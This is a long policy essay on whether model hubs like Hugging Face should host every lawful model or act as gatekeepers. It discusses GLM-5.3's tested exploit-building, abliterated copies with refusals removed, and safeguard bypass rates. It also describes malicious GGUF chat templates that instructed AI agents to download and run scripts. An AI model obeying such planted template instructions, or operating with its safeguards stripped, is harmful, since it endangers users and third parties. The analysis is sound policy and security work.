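The argument from cost holds that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, an idea borrowed from the economics of accidents. With open weights, prevention gets much harder after publication. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model, even if the hosting platforms withdraw it. The hub can check the file once before it spreads, whereas afterwards the police have to find each fraudster and software companies have to fix each flaw before someone exploits it.

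At least one developer has accepted part of this reasoning. Z.ai made the model that helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in. In August 2026 it held back the weights of that model's successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

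The best capability evidence for gatekeeping comes from tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, run in sealed-off environments, of whether the model could build exploits, meaning working code that takes advantage of a software flaw. On a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to trusted defenders, built 56. On a second benchmark, which required taking full control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none.

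The team also had people work alongside the model. In one session, a researcher gave GLM-5.3 less than an hour of attention over a day. The model found several previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a computer when its owner visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, needed 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing to combine two publicly known flaws.

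The team then tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers also made a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. This copy complied with every request in one set of tests. On two of three benchmarks of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 2% and 3%, while general scientific ability stayed much the same. Other developers published their own altered copies within days of the launch.

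Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to find open weights alarming. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's capabilities, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and putting it about four months behind the best American systems. The 12% figure comes from flaws that were already known, so an up-to-date browser should be safe from many of them. It also measures what the model could do in a laboratory, not how many people attackers have harmed with it. But an attacker who fails can run the model again.

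The study alone doesn't make a case for gatekeeping by hubs. According to Kumari, Anthropic asked governments to test such models independently and developers to put safeguards around them. Anyone arguing that Hugging Face has a duty to act as a gatekeeper must also show that the hub's decision would make a difference.

There are good reasons to doubt that gatekeeping would work for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as an admission that governments can no longer keep strong hacking tools from malicious people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and another leading open model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far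 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If open models catch up this quickly, a hub that refuses one may gain very little time.

Even a few months' delay can help defenders a lot, though. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But Anthropic had kept the model's weights private. A hub could give defenders a similar head start only if the developer cooperated or the other hubs also refused to host the model.

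A model's developer can sometimes prevent harm more easily than the hub can. Z.ai chose the training data for the original GLM-5.3 and could test the model before anyone else had it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. But Z.ai has no control over altered copies, and the uploader may be an anonymous hobbyist who wants the safeguards gone. The hub is then the last organisation that can act before the file spreads, so the argument that it can prevent harm most easily is strongest for altered copies.

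### The publishers of altered models

The people who make these copies think gatekeepers misunderstand them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, quotes him alongside security experts who disagree. Weidmann compares AI to a search engine, which criminals also use. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, he also argued that very few companies now decide what a model may discuss, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is making sure his tool stays available if hubs start removing the models people make with it.

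The company Abliteration.ai sells access to altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web page. Its co-founder says that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Customers can add their own restrictions, but the company hasn't yet set up robust identity checks, so it can't be sure that its customers are defenders.

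Uncensored models have lawful uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help with catching criminals and with cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a US research centre, said the police might use one to simulate an attack. The same NPR story describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to plan a bombing, and a forum where one user recommended Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. These anecdotes cannot show how common either kind of use is. People run the models on their own machines, so neither the developer nor the hub can see what they ask.

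Andrew Arditi, whose research with colleagues in 2024 helped lay the scientific foundations for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

Weidmann is right that removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the original. Removing refusals does make a model more likely to help someone who means harm, but simple techniques already got past the original's refusals at least 64% of the time. A hub that removed the altered copies of GLM-5.3 and kept the original would stop few users beyond the least determined. To do more, it would have to restrict the original, which is also the version most defenders would want.

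Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks even the first step is worth taking. He accepts that determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone, without restriction, a model with them already removed. The difference is shrinking, because software can now remove safeguards in as little as a few minutes on a cheap laptop. But running the full GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, so a free download is of limited use to someone with only a laptop. That person could use a paid service like Abliteration.ai's instead.

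### Benefiting from the traffic

Supporters of gatekeeping argue that a company that gains from a risky activity should also pay to make it safer, much as Union Pacific, which earned money from carrying chlorine, had to pay to comply with the safety rules. Some early hubs, such as Algorithmia, founded in 2013, took a fee whenever a customer queried a model that someone else had uploaded. Hugging Face lets people download models for free and charges for extra storage, computing and priority, but the free models still help it by attracting people who may later pay.

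But benefiting from an activity doesn't make a company the judge of it. Telephone companies earn money from fraudulent calls, yet few people want them to listen in. A company can also give up what it earns from a customer without dropping the customer. Cloudflare kept protecting a site that opposed LGBTQ+ rights and donated all of the site's fees to an organisation that supported those rights. Similarly, UPS had to give up its payments from illicit pharmacies but did not have to stop carrying medicines.

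Giving away the profit from an undressing app would not help the woman in the picture. A better reason to consider revenue is that it can pay for precautions. A hub with paying customers can afford more moderators and safety tests than the volunteers who upload most of its models. The argument from revenue is therefore a good one about who should pay for safety work, but it doesn't help much in deciding which models to remove, and on its own it is the weakest of the four.

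### People who never use the hub

AI Forensics also put its own image-editing Space on Hugging Face. The app collected visitors' requests but made no images. Within a week it received 1,081 submissions, and 73% of them were sexual, although nothing on the page marked it for adult use. Most visitors wanted to undress the person in the picture they had uploaded, and 95% of the people pictured were women. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

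The women had no dealings with Hugging Face and never accepted its terms. They could not take their business elsewhere, and most presumably don't know that someone uploaded their photograph. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that platforms which distribute such models and moderate them poorly can amplify the abuse. A hub that declines to judge is still choosing to let the uploader and the visitor get what they want while the person in the picture is harmed.

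The same reasoning applies to refusals, which also harm third parties. When commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators in July, anyone whose data the intruders might have taken had an interest in a quick investigation. Rules also spread beyond their first use. After Cloudflare dropped neo-Nazis, governments quoted its justification to target human rights groups. A hub that starts removing models to protect women from deepfakes should expect requests to remove models used to mock a president.

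Refusing to host a model can also harm strangers, which is a reason to write narrow rules, but it doesn't show that a neutral host is blameless. The hub has to compare the harm from hosting a model with the harm from refusing it, and the answer will differ from model to model. Hardly any lawful users would miss an app that undresses people in photographs, while a great many would miss GLM-5.3. The case for gatekeeping to protect bystanders is therefore strongest for tools built for a single abusive purpose, and weaker for general models that some people misuse.

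### Duties that policy papers propose

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose specific tasks for hubs, some more demanding than others. The least demanding is in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which notes that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can write terms of service under which they remove models modified for harmful purposes. Most of the other options it lists are for developers, such as filtering training data or releasing a model to progressively larger groups.

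*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It groups providers of distribution platforms with the developers and investors who make advanced models possible, which would make a hub partly responsible for whether a release is safe. That responsibility is broad and hard to translate into a moderator's daily work.

Anyone who gets access to a gated model on Hugging Face can upload an ungated copy or retrained version. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) proposes that hubs apply the original restriction to every copy and derivative, and use automated similarity checks to find them. It also suggests that hubs might slightly alter the weights in each download so that they can trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it. Such marks would probably catch careless people more often than determined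 ones. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warned that developers could not yet watermark open-weight models in a way that users couldn't undo.

The longest list is in *Monet* (2026), a study of image generators that people have adapted for harmful services. It asks hubs to:

- share identifiers or hashes of models that break the rules, where a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file;
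- track the models those were built from, and the copies on other sites;
- tell other platforms when they remove a model;
- screen datasets, document where the data came from and control access to sensitive sets;
- add their own safety checks when they run a model, instead of relying on safeguards that the uploader may have taken out.

Gatekeeping is easiest to defend when the hub runs the model itself, because it can check each request and each image while leaving the file available for researchers to download. Hubs can also share file hashes easily, but these are easy to defeat because any change to a file changes its hash. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting access, on its own, pushes people towards sources that are harder to govern. Cooperation between hubs would partly answer this objection.

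Judging a model before it spreads is much harder. *Monet* classified models by their descriptions and acknowledges that this may miss uploaders who hide a model's purpose. Hubs could instead test the models themselves, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), they can't yet do so routinely because there are too many models, they are built in different ways, and new ones arrive all the time. Checking whether someone could retrain a model to be harmful is especially expensive, because the tester has to do the retraining. Hugging Face could start with the 200 models that account for about half of its downloads, but a less popular model, such as a voice cloner made for fraud, could still do harm.

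## Positions between neutrality and gatekeeping

A hub can take four positions between carrying every lawful model and judging each one. It can make a model harder to reach instead of removing it, act only in one situation that it names in advance, hold some of its services to stricter rules than others, or leave the judgement to somebody else. A hub can combine these positions because they settle different things: how severely it acts, what prompts it to act, which services the stricter rules cover and who decides. All four start from a minimum that supporters of neutrality and supporters of gatekeeping both accept.

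### The undisputed minimum

Supporters of neutral hosting and supporters of gatekeeping agree that a hub should remove plainly illegal material and scan for malware. Hugging Face's content policy allows the company to remove content or disable access to it, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Clear violations of the law or the policy are "subject to immediate action", in the wording ConductAtlas quotes.

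Under EU law, a host becomes liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and fails to remove it quickly. The word "plainly" matters because this knowledge has to be specific, and the illegality has to be apparent without a detailed legal or factual examination. Gorwa and Veale explain that this limit keeps platforms from having to judge what is legal online.

Content is often less clearly illegal than it sounds in a complaint. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, under a US law against tools that get around copy protection. GitHub complied, and users protested. GitHub then restored the program, apparently after lawyers advised that it only used ordinary web technology and did not break any protection covered by the law. GitHub needed both legal and technical expertise to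 work out what one small program did, and it is much harder to tell what most models do.

Keeping out malware takes more than a virus scanner, as a case from November 2026 shows, though it looks like the easier half of the minimum because nobody defends malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones from two accounts. All five offered "uncensored" or "abliterated" language models in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

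Besides the model's weights, a GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

One account, Mir2k, attached a Windows trojan to the end of two model files, after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files never read that part, so the models worked normally. The templates were harmless until 26 November, days after the uploads, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of commands. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the trojan could then steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The other account, timdedid, hid no trojan in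 its three models. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their templates instructed any AI agent that could run commands to download and run a script.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01, that the count reached 2,807 before Hugging Face took the models down on 29 November. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, because one person can download a file several times and the attacks needed a further step to work. On 29 November, Cornelißen found an identical copy of one file still available on Ollama, another source of models for home computers.

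Hugging Face was already scanning for malware. According to its *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans a repository each time someone changes it, and if it finds something, it warns users and advises the owner to remove the file. That advice is not much use when the owner is the attacker. Cornelißen also reports that the scanner covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which would leave out many language models. Even a scan of the whole file could have missed one of the trojans, because Mir2k had compressed it, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. The templates are harder still to catch, because a malicious instruction to a model is written as an ordinary sentence.

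Hugging Face also had a warning in June 2025, when Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells protection for AI systems, showed it how to hide instructions in GGUF templates. According to the company, the platforms it contacted did not consider this a flaw in their own systems and left users to vet the models they download. Pillar Security had a commercial interest in publicizing the risk, but the November attacks used the method it had described.

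A neutral host should have removed all five models as readily as a gatekeeper, without needing a view on whether uncensored models should exist. A hub that banned such models would have caught these five only because the attackers happened to choose that lure. The minimum has to grow as attacks change, though. A hub that takes it seriously now has to inspect templates and recheck each one whenever its owner edits it.

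### Adding friction

None of this helps with a file that does exactly what its user wants. The mildest response to such a file is friction, which makes a model harder to find or use but leaves it on the hub. Gorwa and Veale found that hubs generally prefer friction to removal when a model has any plausible good use.

When its community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers adding friction by showing the model less prominently in the trending tab and in feeds, or by asking the owner to turn on gating, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's content policy also lists "Unranking the Content" among its measures. A hub can go further and switch off the browser demo, or the button that sends a model straight to a rented server at Amazon or Microsoft. It could also leave that button off until its staff have reviewed the model. Another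 option is to require users to log in before downloading, as GitHub apparently did in 2018 for a well-known face-swapping program, though it seems to have dropped the restriction the following year.

Friction is a suitable response to harms that depend on convenience. Many of the people who sent photographs to AI Forensics' decoy app on Hugging Face would presumably not have installed an image model at home to do the same thing. Mistakes also do less damage. If a hub wrongly hides a medical model, researchers lose some time finding it, whereas wrongly removing it might end their project.

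Friction does much less to stop anyone willing to work for an afternoon to get around it. GPT-4chan posted more than 30,000 messages on the board whose posts it was trained on before its creator shut it off. He was running the bot himself, so disabling the demo on Hugging Face would not have prevented any of them. Gorwa and Veale call switching off demos a fairly limited response because people can easily run a downloaded model elsewhere and many of the worst risks come from large-scale use.

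Users of gated repositories must identify themselves and accept a licence to get access. Clicking to accept a licence binds users more firmly in law than merely having the chance to read it, and users who have given their names may behave better or at least be easier to find. But hubs do not check the contact details, so someone planning to clone voices for fraud can invent an email address. Gorwa and Veale suggest that this kind of gating could amount to "friction theatre", a psychological hurdle that does little to prevent abuse.

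A hub can limit a model's downloads to approved users, but someone has to vet them. For Llama 2, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list supplied by Meta. Meta is a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, while a hobbyist who uploads a voice cloner has no staff to vet applicants and may not want to. The hub could verify identities itself or pay an outside firm to do it, but users would then have to show a passport to download a file. Even then, an approved user can pass the file on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers, and people soon put it on BitTorrent, a network for sharing files directly between computers.

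Hugging Face staff looked for a form of licensing or gating that would restrict GPT-4chan to research. They could not find one, so they blocked access altogether.

Friction can also hide a decision from the people it affects. An uploader will notice if the hub deletes a model, but may never learn that the hub has ranked it lower. A hub could therefore make every model it disliked harder to find and still appear open to all. Gorwa and Veale could not tell how much Hugging Face relied on reduced visibility, because the company did not routinely publish such decisions.

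### Acting only on a narrow trigger

A hub could instead leave lawful files alone except in one situation defined in advance. GitHub adopted such a rule in 2021, after a removal that angered many users.

In March of that year, GitHub took down proof-of-concept code (a working demonstration of an attack) that targeted Exchange, the email server software made by GitHub's owner, Microsoft. The code used four flaws, known together as ProxyLogon, that several hacking groups were already exploiting.

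Security researchers objected strongly. They normally publish such code once the software's maker has issued a fix, and they build their reputations partly on doing so. Gorwa and Veale attribute the anger partly to suspicion of Microsoft and partly to a fear that GitHub was becoming too restrictive about tools that defenders need. GitHub also hosts Metasploit, a toolkit of exploits that testers use against the systems of companies that hire them. Metasploit includes EternalBlue, a set of attacks on Windows that reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency and was later used to spread the WannaCry ransomware.

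GitHub left EternalBlue up even though it also attacks a Microsoft product, so simple favouritism is a less convincing explanation for its removal of the Exchange exploit. Timing may explain the decision better, since hackers were breaking into Exchange servers that month. GitHub had no published rule covering the case, so its critics could not know which consideration had decided it.

In April GitHub circulated a draft policy to remove malware tools used "in support of ongoing and active attacks". Researchers were unhappy with that wording, which could have justified the March removal. The final policy, as it stood in June 2023, was narrower and focused on cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware during an active attack. In those cases GitHub mainly responds by blocking automated downloads while still letting people fetch the files by hand. Malware that needs its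 next component from GitHub then stops working, but researchers can still study the code. Under this policy the Exchange code would probably have stayed online unless attackers were fetching it directly from GitHub.

The main advantage of such a trigger is that the host only has to establish a fact about its own servers. It doesn't have to predict what strangers will do, or decide whether a tool is more useful to attackers than to defenders. Uploaders know in advance what will lead the host to act, and the host's owner has less room to protect its own products. Hugging Face has kept more discretion. According to ConductAtlas, its policy says that as machine learning develops, it "may also moderate other types of Content" beyond the categories the policy names.

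An exchange on Hugging Face shows the sort of mistake a narrow trigger prevents. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a repository as suspicious. It contained a 44-byte file that demonstrated a bug in a program for reading GGUF files. A reply pointed out that the repository explained the bug and proposed a fix, as researchers normally do when they disclose a flaw, and Lionhearrtt acknowledged the mistake. A moderator working through hundreds of reports might not have read the explanation.

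GitHub's condition for stepping in would rarely apply to AI models, though. Malware often has to contact a server during an attack, and the host can cut off that contact. A downloaded model runs on the attacker's machine without any further contact with the hub. The policy would cover Mir2k's trojans, because Hugging Face was delivering them to victims, but not a fraudster who downloaded EchoVoice and used it to deceive someone a month later.

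A hub could widen the trigger to include attacks that happen elsewhere, as GitHub's first draft did. But that would bring back the difficulties of acting on known misuse, and the model would probably have spread before the hub resolved them. The narrow version is a good rule for what happens on a hub's servers, but it doesn't settle most of the dispute about hazardous models.

### Dividing duties by service

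A third approach sets a different rule for each of the hub's services. The hub would store any lawful file and let anyone download it, but would be responsible for whatever it runs, ranks or promotes. Volokh's distinction between hosting and recommending supports this approach, as does the comparison between selling a printer and printing counterfeit banknotes.

This approach makes the work manageable, because Hugging Face can't study three million models closely but could have someone look at the few dozen on its trending list. Such a review might have caught an attack in May 2026. OpenAI had just released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. An account called Open-OSS uploaded a fake version that ran a program to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. The fake reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000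 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers had probably inflated both numbers.

A list that ranks every model by downloads and likes is neutral, but anyone who can fake those counts can reach the top. This was part of the problem in the case described in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake repository had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, so a reviewer who compared the two accounts might well have spotted it. The hub could have made that comparison without checking the other three million repositories.

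A hub can check even more when an app runs on its own machines. In October 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 fake login and payment pages among Hugging Face's Spaces, imitating brands such as Microsoft, PayPal and Netflix. Twenty-nine of them showed signs of having been made with DeepSite, a Hugging Face tool that builds websites from written instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. More than half had been up for over a year. All were offline or paused within two weeks of Aikido's report. Aikido suggested that platforms screen new pages for any that collect passwords and forward them to a messaging service, which a hub can do for any app it runs. Thirty-six of the 42 pages forwarded passwords this way, through Telegram or Discord.

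There would still be a lot to check. In late November attackers used 175 accounts to create at least 3,501 Spaces in one day, aiming to steer players of the online game Roblox towards password-stealing software. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after the security company JFrog warned about them. The attackers appear to expect each batch of pages to last only a couple of days. A duty to answer for Spaces would therefore require automatic checks at publication, with people reviewing the doubtful cases.

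These were frauds on visitors, so a neutral host would remove them too. The same division would work differently for lawful but hazardous models. Hugging Face could store a general image editor but refuse to run it in a Space unless the app blocked requests to undress people. It could host EchoVoice but keep it off the trending list. The developers would lose only free publicity and computing, which a hub has no obligation to provide.

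Both "promoting" and "running" a model need careful definition. If a hub were responsible for every model it ranked, including in search results, it would end up responsible for every model it hosts. A workable rule might treat a model as promoted only when the hub shows it to people who did not ask for it. Running a model could mean supplying the computation. That definition covers Spaces, but it is unclear whether it covers paid inference, because outside companies run those models. One-click deployment to Amazon raises a similar problem. If the rule covered only the hub's own hardware, a hub could avoid its duties by sending visitors to another company's hardware.

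The more serious objection is that the most dangerous users want only the file. Someone planning to break into a hospital's network would download the model rather than use a public demo on Hugging Face, where the operator could watch. Setting different rules for each service therefore works well against abuse by casual visitors, which is a large share of the harm from undressing apps, but poorly against the cyberattacks people fear from GLM-5.3. It would be considerably better than treating every service alike, but it can't be a complete policy for hazardous models.

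### Letting others judge

Hugging Face already relies on outsiders to find malware. JFrog's scanner examines model files for malicious behaviour, and the hub displays the results, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog designed the scanner to produce few false alarms, since code inside a model file is often harmless. Cisco has said it will provide scanning for every public file uploaded to the hub. Düzgün's scan also came from outside, and Hugging Face disabled the five models after learning of it.

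The arrangement works for malware because others can check the finding. Cornelißen, for example, identified the copy on Ollama by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one Düzgün had published. A claim that a model would help criminals is much harder to check, because two competent laboratories might test the same model and disagree about how much it adds to what a hacker can already do.

Gorwa and Veale propose that hubs publish templates for "evidence packs", which would set out what a person must supply when asking a hub to act on a model. A pack could document misuse outside the hub, or show that the model could cause a certain kind of harm. The evidence required would depend on the complaint. For example, someone claiming that a model reproduces private data would need to supply the results of a recognised method for extracting such data. Gorwa and Veale compare the packs to model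 cards, which gave developers a standard form to fill in.

For EchoVoice, a useful pack might identify the exact file, report how often listeners mistook its output for the real speaker, and give the same figure for voice cloners that are already easy to get. The comparison matters because removing EchoVoice would achieve little if ten other models on the hub fool people equally well. The hub's staff would still make the decision, but they would start from a repeatable test instead of an angry message.

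Packs would also suit hubs' limited resources, since hubs are small companies compared with the social networks. Gorwa and Veale think hubs neither can nor should analyse every model for every harm. Universities, charities and security firms have much of the expertise needed. Social networks already use outside fact-checkers and "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority.

But a standard form does not settle how much evidence is enough. The EU's rule on illegal content relies on a careful business being able to recognise a violation when someone points it out. Evidence about a model may need scientific analysis to verify, and a hub without that expertise would have to trust the sender. Some senders will have their own motives. The most detailed evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. It would be foolish to ignore Anthropic's tests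 for that reason, but also to let a company get its rivals' models removed by submitting enough paperwork. Packs are also likely to concentrate on famous models, because thorough tests are expensive and few people will pay for one on a voice cloner with 40 downloads.

A public body could take over more of the judgement by writing hazard rules that every hub applies, much as safety agencies did for railways that carry chlorine. Such rules would have two advantages over evidence packs. They would bind all the hubs in a country, so an uploader could not move to a less strict one there. They would also come from officials who answer to the public, give reasons and offer a route of appeal, whereas a hub answers mainly to its owners.

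A hub that applied a public body's rules would depend on the quality of those rules and on the government behind them. Models appear and change faster than agencies usually write regulations. Governments also disagree about what counts as a hazard. In January 2021 the Chinese authorities asked GitHub to remove software that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, saying it harmed "national honor and interest". Many of the repositories remained available in Europe, so GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide. A hub that applied whatever rules a public body gave it would have had no basis for refusing. It would still have to judge which governments' rules to apply, and where.

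### One model under six policies

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose hacking ability Anthropic tested, is a good case for comparing the positions because it is obviously useful to both defenders and attackers. The table applies each position separately, adding only the undisputed minimum. Under most of them, a capable attacker could still get the weights. Gatekeeping or a strict outside ruling could prevent this, but friction could do so only if the developer agreed to gate the model and vetted applicants properly.

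| Position | What the hub does with GLM-5.3 | Who can download the weights from the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral hosting | Hosts the original and the copies with safeguards removed on the same terms as any other lawful model | Anyone |
| Gatekeeping | Assesses the model's hacking ability before release, then hosts, restricts or refuses it; probably removes the altered copies | Anyone, approved users or nobody, depending on the assessment |
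| Friction | Keeps it off the trending list, switches off demos and one-click deployment, and asks the developer to gate it | Anyone, or anyone who passes the developer's gate |
| Narrow trigger | Does nothing unless attackers use the hub's servers in an active attack, then blocks automated downloads | Anyone, though during an attack only by hand |
| Duties by service | Stores the files, but promotes the model only after a review and runs it only with checks on requests | Anyone |
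| Judgement by others | Hosts it until an evidence pack meets the hub's published standard or a public body restricts it | Anyone at first, then whoever the decision allows |

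## Concentrated hosting and what one hub's refusal achieves

Supporters of gatekeeping and supporters of neutral hosting both cite the size of Hugging Face. If most people get their models there, refusing a hazardous model keeps it away from many of them, but mistakenly refusing a harmless model prevents it from reaching most of its audience. The strength of both arguments depends on how many people rely on the hub and how many would find a refused model elsewhere. Researchers have good data on downloads from Hugging Face but almost none on what people do after a refusal.

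### How much people rely on one hub

The most complete data come from Hugging Face's own records. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which four Hugging Face employees helped write, reports 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. They call the hub the primary global platform for sharing open weights. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, call it the "primary destination" for open models. They followed about 1,500 leading language models, which had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026.

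Neither study gives the hub's market share, because neither counts downloads from its competitors. Lambert and Brand note that a lot of traffic may go through ModelScope, and that a company can download a model once and run its own copy indefinitely. Automated systems, however, inflate the count by repeatedly downloading the same small models. Hugging Face probably has most of the market for open language models, at least outside China, but any exact percentage is a guess.

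The pattern is different for image models. *Monet* searched eight hubs for image models whose descriptions advertise something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. This broad definition of "harmful" covers copies of cartoon characters as well as sexual images of real people. The search found 23,947 models, counting copies on different hubs separately. Civitai had 10,678 of them, a site called CivArchive had 8,318, and Hugging Face had only 621. But CivArchive is a catalogue of links to files on other sites, and 2,099 of those 8,318 entries link to Hugging Face. Most of the linked repositories have an empty description or none, so someone searching Hugging Face would be unlikely to find them.

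Hugging Face may also matter less to people who build applications with uncensored language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 such applications on GitHub. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, which has its own model catalogue, while those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

### The software that runs models at home

The software that runs models on home computers partly explains how people come to use one hub instead of another, which download counts don't show. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies this software through a free program called llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 so that Meta's first LLaMA model could run on an ordinary processor instead of an expensive graphics card. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models locally, depend on it.

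The researchers collected the 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They worked out each change's purpose, such as supporting a new chip or model, from the files it touched. They identified contributors' employers from the project's membership list, email addresses and GitHub profiles. To understand why companies took part, they read announcements, blog posts and the project's own discussions.

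They found that Hugging Face had built much of the software that gets models from its website onto users' computers. It added a script that converts models from the hub's usual format into GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads, and a feature that loads models straight from the hub. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became full-time Hugging Face employees. Volunteers had meanwhile become less important, with individual contributors' share of accepted changes falling from roughly 65% in the project's first quarters to about 30% by 2026. The companies that release models do little to make them run in llama.cpp. They made 6.7% of the changes to the code for their own models, compared with 34.4% for the core team.

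Lee and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face is approaching an "obligatory passage point", the sociologist Michel Callon's term for a place that everyone has to go through to get something done. "Approaching" is the right word, because the study shows what developers built and doesn't measure how many people use it. The llama.cpp program is still open source and will run a GGUF file from any website or a memory stick. If Hugging Face refused a model, users would lose the easiest way to get it, but they could still run a copy from elsewhere.

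Losing the easiest way to get uncensored models could still matter a great deal. According to 10a Labs, developers were creating about 30 applications a month with these models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, as Ollama's catalogue matured, months before Weidmann's tool for removing refusals caused a surge in the supply of such models. The Dolphin family of models is in 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Ollama users being able to install it with a single command. The timing of the rise is only a correlation, and applications of all kinds were multiplying in 2025. But it fits the common-sense view that many developers use whatever is easiest to install, and some of them would presumably give up if it disappeared.

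### Where refused models go

Meta's first LLaMA model is the best-known case of a model spreading against its owner's wishes. Meta began offering it to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be sending takedown requests to control the spread.

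In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) alleged that most copies of one GitHub repository infringed its rights as much as the original did. GitHub records which repositories users have copied from which, so it was able to apply the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. But no company could delete a file that BitTorrent users were sharing from their own computers. Meta's refusal to publish the model openly had been effective for about a week.

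Some developers want to build whole hubs on this principle. *Decentralized Technologies for AI Hubs* (Blythman, Arshath and colleagues, 2023) notes that Hugging Face had come under pressure to restrict or remove models, and proposes storing models on a peer-to-peer network instead. Each file's address is computed from its contents, so anyone with a copy can supply it, and the person downloading it can check that it is the right file. If one computer drops the file, others still offer it at the same address. The proposal is a design, with no evidence that many people would use such a hub. Users would also need a catalogue of model addresses, and whoever ran the catalogue could still moderate it.

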